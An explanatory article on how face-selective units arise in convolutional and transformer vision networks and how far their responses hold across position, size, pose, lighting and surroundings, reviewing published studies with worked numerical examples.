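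To exclude simpler explanations, the researchers used categories with matched brightness, contrast, object size and position, and comparable similarity between images. Face units responded much less to scrambled faces, and less to images that kept the texture of a face without its overall form, so local features such as an eye or a patch of skin are not enough to activate them. But the units might still respond to a coarse template, such as a light oval with dark areas in the usual places, because scrambling destroys that layout too. The images that the researchers reconstructed as the units' preferred input looked roughly like faces, which is consistent with such a template.

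When units are selected on a small image set, some will also qualify because of peculiarities of those images. Baek and colleagues tested their units on four new sets of 16 to 50 faces, and the units still responded more to faces than to objects, but the test included no new objects. When Prince and colleagues changed both the faces and the objects, the units they had found in an untrained AlexNet did not keep their preferences. In layer fc6, 14.6% of units were selective for faces, bodies, scenes or words before training, compared with 35.7% after. The average preference was also about half as strong before training.

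This is a serious objection to calling the untrained units face detectors. A detector has to work on images and objects that were not used to find it. The two tests use different images and emphasise different layers, so they do not contradict each other outright, but the one by Prince and colleagues is more demanding.

Untrained units can also tolerate some changes in the image. Baek and colleagues report that their face units kept their preference over a fairly wide range of sizes, positions and rotations. Cheon, Baek and Paik (2022), in *Invariance of object detection in untrained deep neural networks*, examined changes of viewpoint more closely. They used computer models of nine kinds of furniture and household object, which let them turn each object by a known angle while controlling brightness, contrast and size.

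Their untrained AlexNets had on average 565 units for toilets, 339 for sofas and 294 for monitors, but only about 32 for each of the other six categories. They then showed the networks the objects from 13 viewpoints between −90° and 90°. On average, the toilet units responded more strongly to toilets than to other objects over a range of 105°, wider than the range over which the pictures stayed similar pixel by pixel. One example unit still responded more strongly to toilets at 45° from the front, but not at 90°.

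Part of this tolerance may come from how the researchers selected the units. The images they used to find object-selective units showed the objects at random angles of up to 30° to either side, so a unit that responded only to an exact frontal view would have been less likely to qualify. The researchers also measured the range later using the same 200 objects per category, seen from more angles. New objects might have given a narrower range.

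Cheon and colleagues also classed some units as invariant, using 50 other objects per category seen from five viewpoints between −60° and 60°. In a typical network, 96 toilet units in conv5 qualified because a statistical test found no significant difference in their responses between viewpoints. This criterion is weak because a unit whose response varies widely from one toilet to the next can pass if that variation hides a real effect of viewpoint. To show that a response stays the same, researchers would have to set a limit on how much it may change and show that the change stays within that limit.

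In a separate test, Cheon and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the invariant units' responses to frontal views only. It recognised objects from other angles about as well as a classifier trained on many angles. A classifier based on units that preferred a single viewpoint did worse when trained only on frontal views. Random weights can therefore provide a limited tolerance of viewpoint that a later classifier can use. However, the classifier needed labelled examples, and the researchers had used labels to choose the units.

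Baek and colleagues tested whether training builds on these initial preferences by comparing untrained AlexNet networks with ones trained on three versions of ImageNet. They measured selectivity as the difference between a unit's mean responses to faces and to other images, divided by the typical spread of its responses. After training on 500 classes without recognisable faces, the remaining face units were less selective than those in untrained networks. The same was true after training on ordinary ImageNet, which includes many faces but has no face class. Only adding the study's own face images as a 1,001st class raised selectivity above the untrained level.

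That last network had a face label, so it doesn't show how a face unit arises without one. The result for ordinary ImageNet is a bigger problem for the usefulness explanation, and it seems to conflict with Prince and colleagues, who found stronger preferences after training. But the two studies measured preference differently. Baek and colleagues averaged over every position that passed their test, including many with a weak preference, so a few highly selective channels could go unnoticed. Their test images were also grey objects on scrambled backgrounds, unlike the photographs used in training.

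The comparison by Xu and colleagues is more relevant to a whole channel like conv5-151, because they measured whole channels. They found much stronger selectivity when the training images included human faces. Random weights may give training a starting point, but no experiment has followed individual channels throughout training to see whether those that become face channels already responded more strongly to faces when their weights were random.

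## How a network builds a response that survives a change of view

A unit that has become selective for faces still has to respond to them wherever they appear in the image and whichever way they are turned. Shared filters and pooling handle much of the change in position. For turned heads, a network can detect several views separately and combine them in a later layer. The views it can detect depend largely on the training images.

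### Shifts

A convolutional filter's response map shifts with the object, so the sum over the map does not depend on the object's position. Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, prove that this sum is completely invariant to shifts when every filter moves one pixel at a time. Let *r(x)* be the response at position *x*. Shifting the image by δ turns the map into *r(x − δ)*, which has the same values in different places and therefore the same sum. The proof assumes that nothing leaves the frame, but it holds for any image, even one unlike anything in the training set.

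Most networks break the condition about moving one pixel at a time. To save computation they skip positions, which is called subsampling. AlexNet's first filters move in steps of four pixels and its pooling windows in steps of two. Zhang (2019), in *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again*, uses a single row of numbers to show what goes wrong:

0 0 1 1 0 0 1 1

Taking the larger number in each pair gives 0 1 0 1. Now move the row one place to the left, so that the number pushed off one end reappears at the other:

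0 1 1 0 0 1 1 0

The same pooling gives 1 1 1 1. The pattern has not changed, but the total has doubled from 2 to 4.

Pooling has two steps, and the second causes the trouble. The first step takes the larger of two neighbours at every position of the original row, which gives 0 1 1 1 0 1 1 1. If the input shifted, this result would shift with it. The second step keeps every second number, which leaves 0 1 0 1 when it starts from the first number and 1 1 1 1 when it starts from the second. Engineers call this aliasing, where a pattern that varies too quickly for the spacing of the samples looks like a different pattern.

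After subsampling, the map is guaranteed to move without changing only if the input shifts by a multiple of the step size. The step sizes of successive layers multiply, so such shifts become rare. Azulay and Weiss give the example of InceptionResNetV2, a much deeper network than AlexNet, where the combined step is 60 pixels and only one in 3,600 shifts meets this condition. In AlexNet's conv5, the combined step is 16 pixels, so one in 256 shifts meets it. After any other shift, the bright spot in channel 151 may change in strength as well as position.

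Azulay and Weiss shrank ImageNet photographs until the shorter side was 100 pixels, placed them on a black background and moved them by one pixel. In some networks this changed the most likely class in up to 30% of cases. With ordinary crops from photographs, it changed between 5% and 14% of the time for VGG-16 and ResNet-50. Azulay and Weiss also trained new classifiers on the output of earlier layers. A one-pixel shift changed the answer less than 5% of the time for classifiers on early layers, and more often for those on deeper layers. This fits what Yosinski and colleagues saw with webcam video, where conv5 was steadier than the layers after it.

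Zhang's remedy is to blur the map before skipping positions, using a low-pass filter that replaces each number with a weighted average of itself and its neighbours. With weights of ¼, ½ and ¼, the original row now gives 0.5 1 0.5 1 and the shifted row gives 0.75 0.75 0.75 0.75. Both add up to 3, so the mean no longer depends on the shift. However, the maximum now falls from 1 to 0.75 with the shift, whereas without the blur it was 1 in both cases. In this example, whether blurring makes a channel more invariant depends on whether the researcher uses its mean or its maximum.

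On ImageNet, Zhang measured how often a network assigned the same class to two differently shifted crops of an image. The widest blur raised this rate from 78.2% to 82.5% for AlexNet and from 89.2% to 91.3% for ResNet-50. Accuracy stayed almost the same for AlexNet and rose by 0.9 percentage points for ResNet-50. AlexNet still classified more than a sixth of the pairs inconsistently, perhaps partly because Zhang left its four-pixel first step unblurred to limit computation.

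The rectifier is another reason blurring is not enough. Azulay and Weiss start with a row of seven numbers, all zero except for a 1 in the middle. Blurring with the weights 1, 4, 6, 4 and 1 and keeping every second number gives 0 4 4 0. If the 1 starts one place further left, the result is 1 6 1 0. Both results add up to 8, but if the rectifier lets through only numbers above 5, all that gets through is the 6 in the second. In networks with Zhang's blur, moving a small picture on a black background by one pixel still changed the predicted class about 15% of the time.

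A network can be completely invariant to shifts. Azulay and Weiss trained one without subsampling on CIFAR-10, a set of 32-pixel-wide images in ten classes. It was fully invariant and about as accurate as a version with subsampling, at around 80%, but the method takes too much computation for large images. Chaman and Dokmanić (2020), in *Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks*, keep the subsampling but use the activations to choose which positions to keep. In Zhang's example, a rule that always kept the set of numbers with the larger total would give 1 1 1 1 for both rows. Chaman and Dokmanić's networks classified shifted images with perfect consistency, even before training, and lost no accuracy.

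### Joining left and right

Turning a head changes its pattern in the image, so pooling over positions cannot make a profile match a filter for frontal faces. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) describe in *Zoom In* how InceptionV1, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, handles turned dog heads. They worked out what individual units respond to and then examined the weights between them.

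Across three layers, InceptionV1 has two mirrored sets of units, one for dog heads facing left and one for dog heads facing right. Units for one direction have negative weights to units for the other, so a strong response to one direction suppresses the response to the other. Some of these units detect a head together with a neck, and respond only when the head is on the correct side. Both sets then feed units that respond to a head facing either way. The weights from the two sets are offset in opposite directions, so the snout ends up at the same point in both cases. Olah and colleagues call this pattern "unioning over cases".

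The researchers were surprised that training had produced anything so elaborate. A unit could tolerate changes of pose much more simply by responding to eyes, fur and a snout in any arrangement. That unit would also respond to a jumble of dog parts, but the difference would rarely show in ordinary photographs.

A toy formula shows what the suppression adds. Let *L* and *R* measure how well an image matches the left-facing and right-facing templates, and let *w* be the strength of the suppression. Then:

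l = max(0, L − wR)

r = max(0, R − wL)

u = l + r

Here *u* is the response of the unit that accepts either direction. The values of *L* and *R* below are invented.

| Image | L | R | u if w = 0 | u if w = 0.5 | u if w = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head facing left | 10 | 4 | 14 | 8 | 6 |
| Head facing right | 4 | 10 | 14 | 8 | 6 |
| Head from the front | 6 | 6 | 12 | 6 | 0 |
| Jumble of parts from both profiles | 10 | 10 | 20 | 10 | 0 |
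| Head from above | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The two profiles give the same response at every strength of suppression. Without suppression, the jumble gives the highest response. Full suppression removes that response, which is why Olah and colleagues compare the circuit to an exclusive "or", a rule that accepts either case but not both. Full suppression also removes the response to the frontal head, because the head matches both templates equally well. A network that has to recognise frontal heads therefore needs weaker suppression, another template, or connections that bypass the two sets. Olah and colleagues report that InceptionV1 has more direct connections, but they do not say how much of the final response comes through them.

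Joining templates extends a response only to views that at least one template matches. Suppose a template gives 10 at its own angle and loses 2 for every 15° that the head turns away from it, and that the joining unit takes the largest value:

u(θ) = maxₖ max(0, 10 − 2|θ − θₖ|/15)

With templates at 60° to the left and 60° to the right, a head turned 45° gives a response of 8, a frontal head gives 2 and the back of the head gives 0. Adding a third template at 0° raises the frontal response to 10 and keeps the response at 6 or more between the two profiles. Six templates would keep it at 6 or more all the way round, and repeating them for three degrees of tilt would take 18. Real templates may respond to a wider range of views, but each new kind of variation can still multiply the number a network needs.

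The same method can provide some tolerance to lighting. An early layer of InceptionV1 has units that detect an edge regardless of which side is darker. They add up the responses of earlier units that detect the same edge with light and dark swapped.

Left and right profiles are a special case because faces are roughly symmetrical. *View-tolerant face recognition and Hebbian learning imply mirror-symmetric neural tuning* (2016) uses this symmetry in a model of face recognition in the brain. If *x* is a left profile and *M* swaps left and right, then *Mx* is approximately the right profile. A symmetrical template *w* matches both equally, since *w · Mx = Mw · x = w · x*. If swapping left and right reverses the template's sign, the two matches have equal size and opposite signs, and squaring them makes the responses equal. A rectifier would set the negative match to zero, so in a network like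 AlexNet only the symmetrical templates would respond equally to both profiles. Neither kind of template makes the response to a profile equal the response to a frontal view.

The weights in InceptionV1 are good evidence that the dog-head circuit exists, but they do not show how much it contributes. Olah and colleagues planned to test their account by editing the weights, but *Zoom In* reports no result. One test would be to switch off the left-facing units. If the account is right, the final unit should then respond much less to left-facing heads and about as strongly as before to right-facing ones. The circuit is also for dogs, and Yosinski and colleagues did not trace the weights leading into channel 151, so the same account may not apply to that channel.

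### Learning from variation

Training can produce these templates because photographs with the same label show different views. If one photograph of a terrier faces left and another faces right, weight changes that raise the terrier score for both will reduce the loss. But the loss doesn't require any single hidden unit to respond equally to both. A network could have separate units for left-facing and right-facing terriers and combine their outputs only in the last layer, when it computes the class score.

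Researchers usually add variation by augmentation, which means training on altered copies of each image under the same label. Common alterations are random crops, which change an object's position and size, and mirror images. Bouchacourt, Ibrahim and Morcos (2021), in *Grounding inductive biases in natural images*, tried to separate the effects of augmentation, the original images and the architecture. They compared trained and untrained versions of ResNet-18 and a vision transformer, using the score:

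Inv = (b − d) / b

Here *d* is the distance between the network's responses to an image and to its altered version, and *b* is the distance between its responses to one image and to an altered version of another. If *d* is 0.1 and *b* is 0.5, the score is 0.8. A score of 1 means the alteration does not change the responses, and 0 means it changes them as much as switching to another image does. The responses come from all the units in the layer before the class scores, so the results do not apply directly to a single unit.

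Before training, ResNet-18 was equivariant to shifts but not invariant to them. Training made both networks more invariant to shifts and to changes in appearance, such as brightness. Average invariance to enlargement stayed the same, and invariance to rotation fell. Most of the gains appeared without augmentation, which added a little invariance to shifts and almost none to changes in size. Bouchacourt and colleagues conclude that invariance comes mainly from the training images.

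A further analysis supports this. It estimated how images in each class differ by finding the alterations that made pairs of them more alike to the network. Training was more likely to increase invariance to these alterations than to others. Of the alterations that made pairs most alike, about 78% changed appearance, such as colour, and 22% changed geometry. The fall in invariance to rotation fits this account, because most photographs are upright and orientation can help tell objects apart.

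Their results also weaken the idea that convolution makes a network invariant to shifts. Adding random shifts to the training images raised ResNet-18's accuracy on ImageNet from 63.5% to 69.1%, less than one percentage point below its accuracy with the full random-crop method. The vision transformer, which has no convolutional layers after it divides the image into patches, was slightly more invariant to shifts than ResNet-18.

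However, this comparison involves architectures that subsample without enough blurring. In Zhang's tests on CIFAR-10, a version of VGG trained without shifted images gave the same answer for two shifts of an image 88.1% of the time. Training on shifted images raised this to 96.6%, using a wide blur instead raised it to 98.1%, and using both raised it to 98.8%. An architecture that blurs enough when subsampling can therefore improve consistency under shifts as much as training on shifted images can. Blurring cannot do the same for a turning head, because turning reveals parts of the head that were hidden before.

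Augmentation also has limits. Azulay and Weiss measured how closely each test image resembled its ten nearest training images. A one-pixel shift almost never changed the predicted class of the images with the closest resemblance, but it changed the class of nearly 30% of those with the least. They attribute this to how photographers frame their subjects. For example, almost all of ImageNet's photographs of Tibetan terriers are centred close-ups of the face, so a network can classify them correctly without learning to recognise a dog that appears small and in a corner.

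In *On the Ability of Deep Networks to Learn Symmetries from Data*, Perin and Deny (2024) tested whether networks that learn to ignore a change, such as rotation, in some categories also ignore it in others. They trained networks on handwritten digits rotated to eight evenly spaced angles. Nine of the digits appeared at every angle, but the tenth never appeared upright. A convolutional network, a vision transformer and a simpler network all did much worse on the missing view than on new examples of the views they had seen. Spacing the angles more closely improved performance on the missing view, but longer training did not.

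Their theory explains both results by treating training as a comparison between new images and familiar ones. The network recognises a missing view if the same digit at neighbouring angles looks similar enough to it and other digits look different enough. Seeing the other nine digits upright does not teach the network a general rule about rotation. The digits rotated flat on the page, which is simpler than a head turning in depth, but there is no obvious reason the harder case would transfer better.

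### Transformers

Vision transformers are a useful comparison because the standard version has no pooling between its layers. It cuts the image into square patches, often 16 pixels wide, and adds a code for each patch's position. *Reviving Shift Equivariance in Vision Transformers* (Ding, Soselia and colleagues, 2023) points out that attention, which links the patches, is equivariant to shifts on its own, but the patches and position codes can disrupt this. With 16-pixel patches, for example, an 8-pixel shift changes what each patch contains instead of moving whole patches along, as a 16-pixel shift would.

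Trained transformers nevertheless cope well with shifts. Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance*, calculated how hundreds of trained networks respond to extremely small shifts. In transformers, the step that cuts the image into patches contributed the most error. Even so, transformers were often more equivariant than convolutional networks, and larger and more accurate networks tended to be more equivariant whatever their design. Researchers can also build this property into transformers, as they can with blurring in convolutional networks. *Alias-Free ViT* (2025) reports about 99% consistency for shifts by fractions of a pixel, in a test where whatever leaves one edge of the image reappears at the other, though the design requires more computation.

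*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) examines the steps by which three transformers build up a response. Single units in transformers often respond to unrelated things, so the study first uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each layer's activations as features, only a few of which are active at once. People then labelled about 6,600 of these features. One feature in the first layer detects an L-shaped corner that lines up with the image patches but misses a corner split between them. A deeper feature responds to the foreheads of many different animals.

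The study also found that early features for contrast combine into detectors for lines and then for curves, much as they do in InceptionV1. In later layers, images of the same class increasingly activate the same features, while images of different classes continue to share few. This would be expected if the network gradually joined different views, but the method cannot show how it would do so. The method averages each feature over all patches, which removes position before the analysis begins, and it bypasses attention, the only part of a transformer that moves information between patches.

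Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Through Circuits*, examine the connections that this method leaves out. They take photographs of one class and make copies in which plausible background replaces the object. They then replace the signal on each connection between the transformer's parts with the signal from the copy, and discard the connections where this makes little difference. The small set that remains is sufficient to recognise the class. Each set covers a whole class, so it does not separate dogs facing left from dogs facing right. Repeating the search for each direction would show whether and where the two sets of connections meet. *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (2026) describes such research on transformers as still emerging, and none of these studies reports a counterpart to the dog-head circuit.

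### Predictions for a face unit

Given these mechanisms, channel 151 should respond differently to the different changes a webcam user can make. If a face slides sideways, the largest value in the channel's map should stay fairly steady, with small rises and falls that repeat every 16 pixels. This steadiness doesn't require training on faces at each position, although such training may reduce the variation.

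Pooling helps little with large changes in size, so the channel would need separate earlier units that respond to small, medium and large faces. The scene network of Zhou and colleagues had units that responded most strongly to people at one scale, as such earlier units would before a later layer combined their outputs.

The effect of lighting should depend on how the light changes. In a network made only of filters, rectifiers and max-pooling, with no added constants, halving the brightness of every pixel halves every activation. A unit that responds more to faces than to other objects would still do so if all the images were dimmed equally, but its responses would be weaker. AlexNet also adds constants and rescales neighbouring activations, so its activations need not halve exactly. A lamp on one side of a face changes the pattern of light and dark, so tolerance to it should depend on whether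 the training images included faces lit that way.

Tolerance to pose should depend most on the training images. Channel 151 should respond strongly to frontal faces and moderate turns, which are common in photographs, and less strongly to faces seen from above or below. Training on mirror images should make its responses to left and right profiles similar, even if both are weaker than its response to a frontal face.

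## How far responses hold across position, size, pose, lighting and surroundings

Testing these predictions requires response curves from single hidden units, measured as one property of the image changes at a time. Few researchers have published such curves. Most have instead measured how often the whole network still names the object correctly, which is easier because it needs only labeled images.

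A network's accuracy is only indirect evidence about its hidden units, because each class score adds up contributions from many of them. If a unit contributes 4 to the correct class's score of 10 and the next class scores 7, the unit's contribution can halve and the correct class still scores highest, by 8 to 7. If the next class scores 9.5, the network's answer changes when the unit's contribution falls by just 1. Accuracy can also drop while the unit's response stays the same, for instance when a new background raises another class's score. Accuracy is even weaker evidence about a face unit in a network with no face class, because that network has no accuracy for faces.

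Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, trained a network much like AlexNet and slid a grey square over test images. For each position of the square, they recorded the probability of the correct class and the total activation of one fifth-layer channel, the one that responded most strongly to the uncovered image. In a picture of people with a dog, the channel's activation depended on the people's faces, while the probability of the correct class depended on the dog, so measuring accuracy on this picture would have revealed almost nothing about the channel.

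### Position and size

Zeiler and Fergus also shifted, resized and rotated five photographs, and measured how far the activations of a whole layer moved from their original values. Small changes to the photographs had a large effect on the first layer. The effect was smaller in the seventh layer, the second of the two large layers before the output, and grew roughly in proportion to the shift or the change in size. The network's output was stable when a photograph was shifted or resized, but generally not when it was rotated. The exception was a photograph of an entertainment centre, which looks similar when rotated.

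Five photographs are a very small sample, and a distance computed over a whole layer can hide how individual units change. The distance is the square root of the summed squared changes, so one unit changing by 10 gives the same distance as 100 units changing by 1 each. A layer with a moderate distance could contain both a unit that kept its response perfectly and one that lost it completely.

Biscione and Bowers (2021), in *Convolutional Neural Networks Are Not Invariant to Translation*, tested much larger shifts. They trained seven convolutional networks to name objects 50 pixels wide at the left edge of a black canvas 224 pixels wide, then moved the objects around the canvas. AlexNet and VGG16 performed at chance without earlier training. Every network did better if it had first learned to classify ImageNet images. On handwritten letters, VGG16 reached 84% accuracy with ImageNet training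 and about 5% without it, where guessing would give 3.8%.

This failure arises after the convolutional layers, so it does not contradict the rule that a convolutional channel's map moves with the object. The first fully connected layer has a separate weight for every cell of every map, and a letter in a new place activates cells whose weights training never adjusted for that letter. When Biscione and Bowers averaged each channel over its map before these layers, an untrained VGG16 scored 98% on the shift test, so the channels had evidently been responding in the new positions. Averaging is not always enough, because ResNet-50 has it built in and still did poorly without ImageNet training. Its errors formed a checkerboard pattern that usually comes from skipping positions.

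Low accuracy at new positions is therefore weak evidence against a channel like 151, because later layers may be unable to use what the channel provides. Training matters for those later layers, which agrees with *Quantifying Translation-Invariance in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018). It found that shifted training images mattered more than architecture for tolerance of shifts in networks trained on handwritten digits.

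Biscione and Bowers also measured the hidden activations directly, in the layer just before the output. Their score works like the one Bouchacourt and colleagues used. A score of 1 means shifting the object leaves the activations unchanged, and 0 means it changes them as much as switching to another object does.

Untrained networks almost always scored below 0.2. After training on one set of objects that appeared all over the canvas, networks averaged 0.83 on sets they had never seen. But the accuracy test required retraining the networks with the new objects in one position, which lowered the score and so weakened the property the test was supposed to measure. One network had learned to name rendered 3D objects anywhere on the canvas with at least 95% accuracy. After further training on the same objects at the left edge, it named only about 80% of them correctly across the canvas.

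These scores still describe a whole layer. For single units, the evidence on position and size comes mainly from the response curves that Le and colleagues plotted for ten faces, and from digit experiments that used the same method as the work on pose described next.

### Pose

Madan and colleagues measured how well single units tolerate a change of viewpoint and compared this with how well the network performed on views it had not seen. One of their datasets contains 15,000 realistic computer-generated street scenes with five car models. The viewpoint runs from the front of the car to its side in five ranges of 18°, giving 25 combinations of model and viewpoint. A second dataset contains photographs of six kinds of toy vehicle on a turntable, taken from six viewpoints.

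For the cars, the researchers reserved five combinations of model and viewpoint for testing, with each model and each viewpoint appearing once. They trained networks on some or all of the other 20. A network might train on images of a Ford Thunderbird from the front and a Mitsubishi Lancer from the side, and then have to recognise the Thunderbird from the side. The total number of training images stayed the same, so networks trained on more combinations had fewer images of each.

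Training on more combinations made the networks much better at the combinations reserved for testing and somewhat worse on new images of familiar ones. The improvement could have come from training on viewpoints closer to those in the test. To rule this out, the researchers started with the closest viewpoints and added increasingly distant ones, and accuracy on the reserved combinations still rose.

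The networks had to name both the car and its viewpoint. Some used the same convolutional layers for both tasks, while others used separate layers for each. Separate layers did much better on combinations of car and viewpoint left out of training, even with only an eighth as many units. Shared layers did equally well or slightly better on familiar combinations, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed the difference.

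Madan and colleagues then averaged the activation of each unit in the last convolutional layer for each combination of category and viewpoint, and calculated the score described earlier, the square root of selectivity times invariance. The median score rose as the networks trained on more combinations, and it was higher with separate layers than with shared ones. Accuracy on the reserved combinations showed the same two patterns. The scores also increased from earlier layers to later ones.

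The differences were much clearer in invariance than in selectivity. To see how this can happen, suppose a unit's rescaled average responses to its preferred car, from front to side, are 1.0, 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, and its average response to other cars is 0.1. More varied training then raises the last two values for the preferred car to 0.8.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Mean for the preferred car | 0.74 | 0.86 |
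| Selectivity | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Invariance | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Combined score | 0.55 | 0.80 |

Selectivity averages over the viewpoints, so weak responses to one or two of them hardly change it. A face unit could similarly have a high selectivity score while failing to respond to many faces in profile.

This is the closest evidence on whether single units keep responding as pose changes, but it is correlational, as the researchers acknowledge. They did not switch off the high-scoring units to see whether accuracy on the reserved combinations fell. Variety in training may improve both the units and the accuracy without one causing the other. The networks also had labels for the categories tested, and cars are rigid, unlike faces, which change shape with every expression.

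The same pattern held for handwritten digits shown in nine positions and for digits shown at nine sizes. Without a final pooling step, ResNet-18's accuracy at naming digits in reserved positions fell to chance, which fits what Biscione and Bowers found about averaging. The digit results suggest that training on varied examples can make units tolerant of size, as it does for pose, although a digit on a blank background is a much easier case than a face in a photograph.

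For ordinary classifiers, most of the evidence on pose is about accuracy, which has varied greatly with pose. In *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) used 3D models of 30 vehicles and street objects to test Inception-v3, an ImageNet classifier. It correctly named 83% of the objects' usual views, but its accuracy on random poses was only 3.09% for the median object. AlexNet also misclassified 99.9% of the poses that had fooled Inception-v3.

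The random poses behind the 3.09% figure varied distance from the camera and position in the frame as well as rotation. Correct answers were concentrated among objects close to the camera, so size accounts for part of the failure. Rotation alone was also a serious problem, since a turn of about 8° to 10° sometimes changed a correct answer to a wrong one.

Later networks did much better. *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses* (2022) reports that very large networks trained on 300 million to 3.6 billion images were quite robust to unusual poses. One of them, a version of EfficientNet, failed on 14.5% of random poses. The 2018 study used different objects and a different range of poses, so the two failure rates are not directly comparable.

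In *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (2024), Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues showed people and networks 51 objects, upright and rotated, without a background. Each image came with a choice of two names, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. With unlimited time, people chose correctly for 98.9% of the rotated objects. The best of five networks that process only images reached 70.1%. Gemini 1.5 Flash, which handles both images and language, reached 97.7%.

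Nearly half of the rotated images were ones that EfficientNet had misclassified, which made the test harder for networks in particular. On the other rotated images, the best image-only network scored 82%. People also did much worse when they saw each picture for only 40 or 150 milliseconds, and their mistakes differed from the networks'.

The success of Gemini 1.5 Flash shows that networks in general are not limited to the low scores of 2018. But a network can still answer correctly about a rotated chair by using separate units for separate views. The 2018 scores remain relevant to AlexNet, and they give no reason to expect channel 151 to respond to a face from every angle.

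A unit can also tolerate one change of pose while remaining sensitive to another. In *Emergence of brain-like mirror-symmetric viewpoint tuning in convolutional neural networks*, Farzmahdi, Zarco and colleagues (2024) presented AlexNet with rendered images of faces and other objects from nine viewpoints, from one profile to the other in steps of 22.5°. For each layer, they tabulated how much its activations differed between each pair of views. They then reversed the order of the views and correlated the new table with the original. The correlation is high if a layer distinguishes a profile from a frontal view but treats left and right profiles alike. It is near zero if the layer responds equally to every view, because the remaining differences are noise.

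For faces, this correlation was below 0.1 throughout the convolutional layers and above 0.6 from fc6 onward. An untrained AlexNet did not show this jump. Replacing fc6 with an average over each channel's final map gave very similar values. This means the last convolutional channels respond to a mirrored face with a roughly mirrored map, and averaging removes the difference in position.

These results support the prediction that channel 151 responds similarly to left and right profiles, at least when its response is measured as the mean of its map. But the correlations describe whole layers, so channel 151 could be an exception.

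Farzmahdi and colleagues examined single units in fc6. For each of 225 objects, they chose a unit whose response varied with viewpoint but was similar for mirrored views. The responses stayed symmetrical when they kept only the parts of the image that contributed most to the response. They then cut those parts into patches and shuffled them, and much of the symmetry remained. A unit may therefore respond equally to two profiles because both contain a nose seen from the side, even if the nose is in the wrong place. This mechanism is simpler than the dog-head circuit that Olah and colleagues described, and it makes a symmetrical response weaker evidence that a unit detects whole faces.

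### Lighting

The most controlled tests of lighting have used face-identification networks. These networks are trained on labels of people's identities, so they learn directly which changes in a face to ignore. AlexNet was not trained on such labels, so the results do not show how a face unit in a general classifier would respond.

Hill, Parde and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Convolutional Neural Networks in the Face of Caricature*, tested a network trained on 5.7 million photographs of 58,020 people. They used laser scans of 140 heads to make images from five viewpoints, ranging from frontal to 60° to the left, under either even lighting or a spotlight. The network's top layer describes each face with 512 numbers. The similarity between these descriptions was enough to tell different people apart almost perfectly across all ten combinations of viewpoint and lighting.

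The top layer nevertheless retained information about lighting and viewpoint. A simple classifier that used the 512 numbers identified the lighting correctly 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Viewpoint could be estimated with an average error of about 6°. At least some units must therefore have responded differently under the two lights.

The spotlight's effect on any one unit could still be small, because a classifier can combine weak evidence from many units. Suppose the responses of all 512 units vary independently and follow normal distributions, and the spotlight shifts each unit's average by the same fraction *d* of its standard deviation. The best combination of the units separates the two kinds of light by *d*√512, or about 22.6*d*, standard deviations. An accuracy of 95% requires a separation of about 3.3, which gives a *d* of about 0.15. With a shift that small, a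 single unit's response curve would look almost flat. A few units that respond strongly to the spotlight could also produce the same accuracy, and only measuring the units separately would show which explanation is correct.

In *Using Psychophysical Methods to Understand Mechanisms of Face Identification*, Xu, Garrod and colleagues tested whether tolerance to changes in pose and lighting learned on some people extends to others. They generated 25 million images of 2,000 artificial faces, with the head and the light each turned up to 30° in either direction. A 10-layer network trained on a random 60% of the images correctly identified 99% of the rest. But nearly every condition in that test had also occurred in training, often for the same person.

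The researchers then split the people into two groups and trained the network on different angles for each. One group might appear only at 15° and 30°, and the other only at −30°, −15° and 0°. At testing they swapped the angles, so the network saw each person at angles it had seen only with other people. Accuracy fell when either the head angle or the lighting was new for that person, and fell most when both were. It fell only slightly when each person's training angles were spread across the range, such as −15° and 15°. This suggests that the network handled lighting that fell between familiar examples more easily than it applied what it had learned from other faces.

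Alcorn and colleagues tested a general classifier on bright, medium and dark versions of their 3D scenes. For the median object, accuracy differed by at most 2.29 percentage points between any two versions. This is limited evidence that the classifier tolerates changes in lighting, because it failed on nearly every pose and its median accuracy was only 3.09%, which left little room for a drop. The test also varied only the strength of the light, which always came from directly above.

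The lighting claim about channel 151 therefore has very little direct support. A useful test would keep the head still and plot the channel's response separately for a dimmer room and for a lamp moved to one side.

### Surroundings

A unit's response to an object's surroundings can be easy to miss. Zeiler and Fergus found a fifth-layer channel whose nine strongest image patches seemed to have little in common. When they reconstructed the pattern that activated the channel, they found that it was responding to the grass in the background. The channel detected grass, and its response stayed high even though the objects in front varied widely.

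Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Salient ImageNet*, looked systematically for such units in a ResNet-50 trained to withstand small, deliberately misleading changes to its images. They chose a network trained this way because its units are easier to interpret. For each of 232 ImageNet classes, they picked the five units in the layer before the output that contributed most to the class score. They calculated a unit's contribution as its mean activation on images assigned to the class, multiplied by the weight connecting it to the class.

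Five online workers judged each of 1,160 pairs of a unit and a class. They saw the five images of the class that activated the unit most, with the active regions marked, and versions of those images altered to increase the activation. They then decided whether the unit responded to the main object, a separate object or the background. The majority chose the main object for 1,000 pairs and a separate object or the background for the other 160, or about 14%. Those 160 pairs covered 93 classes. For space bar, miniskirt and seatbelt, all five units responded to something other than the main object.

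The 14% figure is not an estimate for all units, because the researchers selected classes partly for how well or badly networks did on them and examined only the five largest contributors to each. Units that responded to something other than the object were more common in fourth and fifth place, so a longer list might have contained a larger share of them. The workers' labels generally applied beyond the first five images. For 152 of the 160 pairs, other workers judged that the unit responded to the same thing in the strongest and weakest of 65 images.

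Whether a unit counts as responding to the object or its surroundings also depends on the class. Singla and Feizi give the example of fingers, which often appear with a sticking plaster but are not part of it. A unit for fingers would count as responding to the surroundings in that class, even though it could be excellent at detecting fingers. The same would be true of a face unit that contributed to the score for "miniskirt". To test whether the face unit responds to faces or their surroundings, researchers would need to show it faces in unusual settings, and also typical settings without a face, such as a collar and shoulders below an empty space.

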